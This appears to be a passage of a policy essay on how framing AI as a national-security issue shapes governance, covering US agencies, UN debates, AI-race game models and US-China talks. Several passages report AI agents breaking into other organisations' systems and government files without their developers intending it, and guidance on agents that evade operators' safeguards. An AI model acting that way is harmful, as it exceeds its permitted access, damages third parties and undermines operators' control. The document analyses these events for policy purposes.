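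Formally, this is far more access than climate change ever had, since no president put the head of American intelligence in charge of climate policy. But the president who gave Clayton the job had dismissed the warnings, and Clayton's first public explanation of the job was about staying ahead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once primacy is a national-security imperative, the administration can call any slowdown dangerous. Clayton's words support that reading, although the review of incident reporting could still lead to a different outcome.

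The Justice Department followed the same priorities. On 5 November it announced its own task force to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the FBI and the department's National Security Division among the task force's members. It will coordinate prosecutions, act as the department's contact with Clayton's Force, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Every threat on its list is a person or organisation that breaks the law. Prosecutors would find it hard to fit the agents of July into that list, because the agents' developer had not meant them to attack anyone.

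In October, CAISI, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency published guidance on such agents, covering systems that act without instructions and get around their operators' rules or safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. All ten practices are voluntary, but the NSA was now helping to advise American companies on controlling their own AI systems, even with no foreign enemy involved.

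### The Security Council takes up AI

Britain called the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, as it had called the first on climate change in 2007. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not trust a few large companies to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood. He asked for better ways to test what such systems could do (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another Council meeting on AI in 2024.

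On 23 September 2026 France brought Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, before the Council. Amodei warned that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, joined them and said that no member of the Council could contain the danger alone. The meeting was an attempt at macrosecuritization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat to all of humanity.

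Their requests were modest by comparison. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*. He also asked for common standards for testing misuse and loss of control, ways for states to check that others keep their promises, and a system for warning other countries about serious incidents.

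The speakers had recent incidents to cite. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with the help of a Chinese model, which had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. On the same day Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached files that were not public. In both incidents the agents came from an American company, and those affected were another American company and the government of an American ally.

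The executives did not persuade the American government. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Council that it should share good practices and leave regulation to each country, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Russia and India had resisted climate advocates in the same chamber, but the resistance on AI came from the United States, which has a veto and is home to most of the leading developers. The executives spoke to the Council but did not get an agreement, though Washington and Beijing were discussing a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

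### Gains and changes of scope

| Step | What needed protection, and from whom or what | Access gained | What narrowed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | The nation, from spies, hostile users and harmful autonomous systems | Classified tests; a task force across departments | Voluntary for companies |
| British institute's new name, February 2025 | The public, mainly from criminals and hostile users | Little that it did not already have | Bias and freedom of speech dropped |
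| American institute's new name, June 2025 | The nation, from weapons, cyberattacks and foreign models | Testing survived a hostile administration | "Safety" dropped; small budget; later, no permanent head and fewer published reports |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | America's lead, mainly from China | A proposed DARPA programme on control; plans for AI incidents | Misinformation, diversity and climate change to leave the risk guide |
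| Threat assessment, March 2026 | America's economic and military advantage, mainly from China | A separate heading for AI | Little on disinformation or repression |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The nation's networks, from cyberattacks | Up to 30 days' early access; NSA expertise | Voluntary; secret threshold; cyber ability only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Other organisations' systems, from the companies' own AI | Independent auditors | Voluntary and unenforceable |
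| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | America's lead, from its adversaries | The intelligence director in charge; a review of incident reporting | Leadership ahead of safety in its mission |
| Incident guidance, October 2026 | Operators' control over their AI agents | NSA and cyber defence staff working on loss of control | Voluntary |

The clearest gains are classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, and early access to models. Gains in funding are harder to find, at least for testing in the United States. Policymakers dropped disinformation and bias more readily than loss of control, perhaps because those two issues had become partisan in America and because it is hard to present a biased hiring program as a threat to the state. None of these steps requires a developer to delay a model that fails a test.

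### What the incidents would have done anyway

Several of these steps followed events that would have alarmed a government however AI was described. Executive Order 14409 came a month after the British institute reported that recent models had beaten the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. After that report, a government would probably have wanted early access to such models even if nobody had compared AI to the Manhattan Project. The security framing probably had more influence on who got that access. The NSA got the leading role and a secret standard, while the Commerce Department's centre, which had once published its findings, struggled to keep a director. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking skill can teach people to hack, but that does not explain why the criteria for trusted partners are also unpublished.

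The incidents contributed more to the accord than security advocates did. Its promise about unintended hacking matches almost exactly what had happened in July, and Trump had shown no interest in the general argument about loss of control. The voluntary terms probably reflect his dislike of regulation, which he would have had anyway. Biden's testing agreements were also voluntary.

The changes of name are better evidence that framing matters, because no accident preceded them. British ministers chose a list of dangers that people cause deliberately, without any change in the governing party. In Washington, a new administration had its own views on diversity and misinformation, so party politics explains at least part of what disappeared there. The security label evidently did not determine how the institutes fared. After they took up similar subjects, the British one kept its funding and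 continued to study loss of control in public, while the American one lost two directors in four months.

The October guidance has the most mixed origins. NIST traces it to the 2025 Action Plan's recommendation on incident response. Officials were already working on the problem before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and NIST had held a workshop on it in May 2026, two months before the attack. The plan probably helped the agencies agree on ten practices sooner, and the attack brought their agreement far more attention.

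## Whether national-security framing feeds an AI race

Jay Clayton justified his new job by citing the risk of not being first, which is the argument that critics of security framing fear most. A government that is afraid of losing to a rival has a reason to accept more danger from its own AI, and so does the rival. Climate policy offers no close parallel, but researchers have built mathematical models of such a race and studied how companies and governments argue about AI.

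### How a race wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams, not states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety level, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it does not, there is a disaster.

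A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how able it or its rivals are. The teams settle at a safety level from which none of them can gain by moving alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium:

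$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If the fraction is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. Teams therefore take less care when there are more rivals or more enmity between them.

If every team can see the others' abilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is only 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles that to 0.4. Setting μ to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

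| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

These figures are so high because a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster in the model, so the differences between them matter more than their size. Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about how capable any team is. This weakens the case for involving intelligence agencies, since much of their work is finding out how close a rival is. But the teams in the model learn only about ability, and inspectors who could show that a rival was working carefully might have a different effect. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement requires.

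Security framing could affect the model through enmity, *e*. Persuading a government that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic raises *e*, whereas Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering it through shared discoveries and joint projects.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race. The possible harms they considered included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. They acknowledged that talk of a race partly described real changes. Industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. A politician who speaks of a race may therefore be both describing and encouraging it, so the effect of the words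 is hard to isolate.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

Armstrong and colleagues varied the fear of a rival but kept the harm from a disaster fixed. A simple game between two states can vary both, though its numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones.

Each state can develop AI carefully or fast. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins, −*d* if it loses and −*D* if there is a disaster, which hits both states. The chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if only one is fast and 30 per cent if both are fast. If there is no disaster, the states are equally likely to win when they made the same choice, and the fast one wins 80 per cent of the time when they did not.

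A state that goes fast against a careful rival faces a 20 per cent chance of disaster. It wins four-fifths of the other 80 per cent of cases, so overall it wins 64 per cent of the time and loses 16 per cent. Its average result is therefore 0.64 − 0.16*d* − 0.20*D*. The same method gives the other rows.

| Choices | Average result for the state | *d* = 0.2, *D* = 3 | *d* = 1, *D* = 3 | *d* = 1, *D* = 6 |
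|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.475 − 0.475*d* − 0.05*D* | 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| State fast, rival careful | 0.64 − 0.16*d* − 0.20*D* | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| State careful, rival fast | 0.16 − 0.64*d* − 0.20*D* | −0.57 | −1.08 | −1.68 |
| Both fast | 0.35 − 0.35*d* − 0.30*D* | −0.62 | −0.90 | −1.80 |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows when a state gains by going fast against a careful rival:

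$$0.165 + 0.315\,d > 0.15\,D$$

Subtracting the third row from the fourth shows when it gains by going fast against a fast one:

$$0.19 + 0.29\,d > 0.10\,D$$

When *D* is 3 and *d* is below about 0.38, a state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. When *d* is above about 0.90, it always does better by going fast. At *d* = 1, for example, a state facing a careful rival gets −0.12 by going fast and −0.15 by being careful. The rival reasons the same way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both go fast and end up at −0.90.

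When *d* is between 0.38 and 0.90, each state does best by matching the other. Both being careful and both being fast are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how much the states trust each other to be careful. At *d* = 0.6, a state should expect to do better by being careful if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that its rival will be careful too, but at *d* = 0.8 that chance has to be about 79 per cent. A speech that makes losing seem worse can therefore lead a state to start racing even if its rival has done nothing new.

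A warning about the technology has the opposite effect. If *d* stays at 1 but *D* doubles to 6, care again becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, since −0.30 beats −0.72 and −1.68 beats −1.80. A minister who hears that AI threatens national security might therefore speed up if the warning made them more afraid of the rival, or slow down if it made them more afraid of the technology.

Both governments also have to believe the warning. If one state puts *D* at 6 while the other leaves it at 3, and both put *d* at 1, the first will be careful and the second fast. The chance of a disaster falls from 30 to 20 per cent, which is still four times as high as with two careful states.

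The game is much simpler than a real race, in which governments make many decisions and can react to each other along the way. It also doesn't let the leader slow down near the end, so it can't represent Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time for safety work.

Some critics doubt that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in a state's own interest because it raises several risks, its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and it makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters most in the middle range of the game, where each state copies the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more pessimistic about how officials would reason, suggesting that they might tolerate a risk of losing control of 10 per cent or more if lagging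 behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

Experiments can test a small part of this question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. The participants did not have a government's advisers or responsibilities, but if governments behave similarly, a warning that the other side is catching up may do more harm than a warning that it is wicked. The pressure to develop unsafely would also be greatest on China, which is behind.

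Closely matched rivals are a concern in other models too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. They found that the race was particularly dangerous when competitors were close, and that safety spending could increase the risk by encouraging states to use immature systems sooner. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a specific weapon.

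### What companies asked for

The models show how fear of a rival could weaken safety rules, and there is some evidence that people use that fear to weaken them. In early 2025, the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines what the large AI companies submitted. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race.

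OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that US state laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, saying a single national framework would protect security and help innovation. Amazon wrote that technological dynamism and open markets served national security best. Companies were now using security language against safety rules, as politicians had used it against climate protesters.

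It is harder to tell whether the security argument changed what the companies wanted. A company that might have to obey fifty sets of state laws has a commercial reason to prefer one federal law, or none. These companies were also writing to an administration that had already declared "dominance" its goal. The argument also predates the current debate and was used when AI safety was not at issue. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

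Anthropic's submission is harder to classify. It supported the goal of American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. Three years after that testimony, after Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations, he called for a slower pace.

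Appeals to the AI race with China have not always succeeded. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would lose the race without it. Congress did not enact the ban, although Republicans controlled both chambers.

Abiri also argues that the bargain makes sense only if a lead lasts, if safety rules cause serious delay, and if arriving first brings more security than rushing takes away. On whether a lead lasts, he cites the Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the site shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment, against China's $9.3 billion.

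Those figures predate the models of 2026, and users' preferences are a rough measure of what a model could do in a cyberattack. Abiri also accepts that even a year's lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects. The narrow gap makes racing less worthwhile, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it also makes the leader less careful, which is awkward for Abiri too.

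### Lower standards for military AI

Armed forces might also weaken their own safety standards. Engineers who build reactors or aircraft work to a risk threshold, a level of danger above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. Another scale grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed, from up to 10 per cent of the time for the least demanding grade to at most 0.01 per cent for the most demanding.

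Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI has not been held to this discipline. Nobody has settled through democratic debate how much risk is acceptable, so companies and AI safety organisations rely instead on general tests of what a model can do. They justify rapid military use by the need to stay ahead of China. Khlaaf and West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence. Its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had said that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and were not recommended for operational use.

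The Pentagon wanted speed in this example, but the same officials might not have insisted on stricter tests even if nobody had mentioned China, since armed forces often want new tools quickly. By Khlaaf and West's own account, American engineers developed the strict thresholds during the nuclear arms race, so a race doesn't always lower standards. The difference, they argue, is that elected representatives and regulators helped set the earlier limits, while AI companies have largely set their own. If that is right, talk of a race does the most damage where no independent body has already set a standard.

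Khlaaf and West also treat warnings about autonomous AI as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025 than it is after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Washington and Beijing

The attack did not lead President Trump to put safety rules ahead of the race. Two months later, in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). On 19 November he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.

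This is probably the clearest sign that the wish to stay ahead can outweigh a loss of control that has already happened. It is not proof, because Trump dislikes regulation in many fields where China hardly matters, and he might have rejected the same rules on purely economic grounds.

China's leaders also describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri thinks concern about this contest influenced China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's requirement that all generative AI services be licensed in advance. But the government kept its security assessments and its demand that AI uphold "core socialist values", so it protected the speed of development without giving up political control. Abiri admits that the evidence about the government's motives is circumstantial,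 because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

Chinese officials nonetheless object when the United States acts on its own security fears. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries.

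The American and Chinese governments each present their own measures as prudent and the other's as an attempt to dominate. American limits on chip exports, for example, may widen the American lead, which would let the United States take more care if it wanted to. But they also give Chinese officials reason to think that losing would be damaging and that Washington will not slow down. In the two-state game, both beliefs give China more reason to move fast.

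### Causes other than the framing

The race would exist without the people who warn governments about AI, though they may have made it more intense or given it new slogans. In February 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described companies' rivalry over researchers, and Xi spoke of the high ground that October. Congress created its commission on AI and national security the same year. Aschenbrenner did not publish his essay until 2024.

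A warning about a rival can also be true. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. People who speak to a defence ministry have reason to mention both.

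What advocates ask a ministry to do matters more than the national-security framing itself. Better protection against theft is somewhat inconvenient for a developer, but it makes the developer's lead last longer and so leaves more time for tests. Cancelling the tests to stay ahead gives up that time. A speech about Chinese spies can lead to both measures, so an advocate who wants only better protection has to say so.

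Security institutions also know how to make agreements with enemies. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. The same difficulty would arise if American and Chinese experts compared methods for controlling their most advanced models. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. Its proposals include an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

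### The US–China channel

The talks between Washington and Beijing are the best evidence that security language can lead to diplomacy as well as racing. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that people must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one purpose was to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. By then, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might exploit it.

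When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and promised another round of talks by November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent thought the talks might cover, among other subjects, autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These security threats come from third parties or the technology itself, so neither government had to describe the other as the danger. Each government also kept its own name for the talks. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Americans called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

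The White House announcement gave no date for the channel to begin. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested how it might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, the news should quickly reach both leaders. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations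 between the two countries would allow.

Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later the Trump administration announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

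Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, if both governments keep to it. But his account comes from a television interview, and he did not define a "major" action. The agreement also concerns weapons, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company.

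As of 21 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working, and it was unclear whether the round of talks promised for that month had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Security institutions deserve only part of the credit for this, since a treasury secretary did much of the negotiating. The channel also does not oblige anyone to slow down. Its main use may be to build trust. In the middle range of the two-state game, a government's choice depends on whether it expects its rival to be careful, and it can judge that better if it hears promptly about the rival's accidents.

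Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The American agencies' October guidance only asks companies to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network in the same way, the US government might first hear of it from the Chinese government.

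## What other threats to humanity show, and where climate and AI differ

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over shared dangers, including atomic energy, biological weapons and the ozone layer, with very different results. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain such differences in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), and some critics of an AI race now rely heavily on it. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023) and died the following March, so other people have had to answer objections to it.

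### Why great powers decide the outcome

Sears (2020) had already warned in *Existential security* that a national-security approach could make threats to human survival worse. In his dissertation, he asked why states so seldom take extraordinary action to protect humanity, a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive it, but states do not do enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger". This test is stricter than the Copenhagen School's because Sears also required the response to work.

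Sears examined ten cases. Four concerned nuclear weapons: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the spread of the bomb, the campaign to ban it, and nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. Two concerned the climate, first as global warming and later as a "climate emergency". The others were biological weapons, the ozone hole, the loss of species and AI. Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*, which summarises the dissertation, lists ozone, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. Sears studied three cases in most detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

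Sears's explanation starts from the absence of a world government. Nobody can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the most powerful states in effect decide whether there is one. If they agree that they face a common threat, they can act and bring other states along. If they see each other as the main threat, they put their own power first and macrosecuritization fails. Sears thought that two ways of presenting a danger compete for leaders' attention, one in which humanity needs protection and one in which the nation does. Which one prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, what influential groups at home want, and what leaders believe about the danger.

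### The ozone treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In 1987, before scientists had proved what was causing the thinning, 24 governments and the European Community signed a treaty in Montreal under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

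The treaty gave reluctant governments reasons to join. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined after richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. The Soviet Union won permission to finish factories already in its five-year plan. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

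The great powers did agree, as Sears's theory requires, but they gave up little by doing so. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes. American officials calculated that preventing skin cancers would benefit Americans far more than the new chemicals would cost them, so the United States had reason to act even if other countries did little. No army could gain an advantage by releasing more CFCs.

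Also, probably no one had securitized the ozone layer before the Montreal treaty. Hough describes Jessica Tuchman Mathews's argument that ozone depletion should become an issue of state security, but Mathews published it in 1989, two years after the treaty. The negotiators had dealt with chemicals, trade and health, which fits Marc Levy's explanation of why the United States responded so well. If ordinary diplomacy solved the problem, the ozone case supports Wæver's preference for ordinary politics at least as well as it supports framing a danger as a threat to humanity.

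### The failure to control atomic energy

Atomic energy was a much harder case. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after two American officials and shaped by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country could lawfully run such a plant itself, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a national plant was secretly making bombs. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, the others would have a clear warning. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan that enforcement depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, and so needed Soviet support.

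President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. On 14 June 1946, he tried to speak for humanity when he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

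Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet support. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker substitute.

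Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this history for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". In Hatz's summary, they attribute the Baruch Plan's collapse to growing Cold War tension, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Baruch spoke of everyone's survival, but his terms let the United States keep the bomb for an unspecified time. The Chinese government might see an American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead in much the same way.

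The United States and the Soviet Union later signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* appeared as American diplomats prepared for the next round of missile talks, in the hope that they could learn from the earlier failure. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the 1968 treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. On that account, national interest made restraint possible without either government having to think on behalf of humanity.

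### How a danger becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (European Journal of International Relations, 2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone's survival. Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have seriously considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armed forces, alliances and strategies depended on the weapons, and getting rid of them had become expensive and difficult.

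This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains as a problem of timing. Early on, a government could control a new technology but does not know enough about its effects to choose sensible controls. Later the effects are clear, but by then people and institutions with an interest in the technology can obstruct those controls.

The article adds a reason why governments may keep taking the risk even after they understand it. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, although a war fought with them would be far worse. If the chance of disaster is *p* in any year, and stays the same, the chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is

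$$1-(1-p)^t$$

If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the risk is about 8 per cent over a president's eight years in office and about 63 per cent over a century. Each leader can reasonably hope that the disaster will not happen during their term, while future generations bear most of the danger. The same reasoning could apply to solar geoengineering, because the warming it had prevented would return quickly if a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying. It might also apply to AI if developers cannot solve the problem of control once and for all and have to keep each new system under control indefinitely.

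In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) draw on nuclear weapons and climate change to argue that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent. If so, rivalry is not the only obstacle, because even friendly governments could get used to a danger.

For AI, the lock-in argument supports acting early, while few institutions depend on the most dangerous systems. But early action is unlikely because experts still disagree about how dangerous loss of control would be. Framing AI as a national security issue could also add to lock-in, because once armed forces plan around an AI system, they too have a reason to keep it, as they did with nuclear weapons.

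### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Futerman applied Sears's theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to win the race to superintelligence. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AI as a danger to humanity, and three described a race with China. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of framing that had preceded failure in Sears's cases.

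Word counts are a crude way to judge an argument, and Aschenbrenner did discuss loss of control. Futerman argues more convincingly that a security establishment might not let developers use a long lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped they would. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Officials who had spent years treating AI supremacy as necessary for national survival would have to decide, when their advantage was greatest, that it was safe to slow down.

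He also thinks the race could lead to war before anyone finished it. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner expected, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a reason to attack first. A programme large enough to build superintelligence would be hard to hide.

Futerman prefers to frame AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, which could support a pause or a joint international project. He accepts that some security measures are useful, such as guarding model files and improving cyber security, but thinks governments could take them through ordinary politics, without presenting AI as a contest for national survival.

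### Objections to Sears and Futerman

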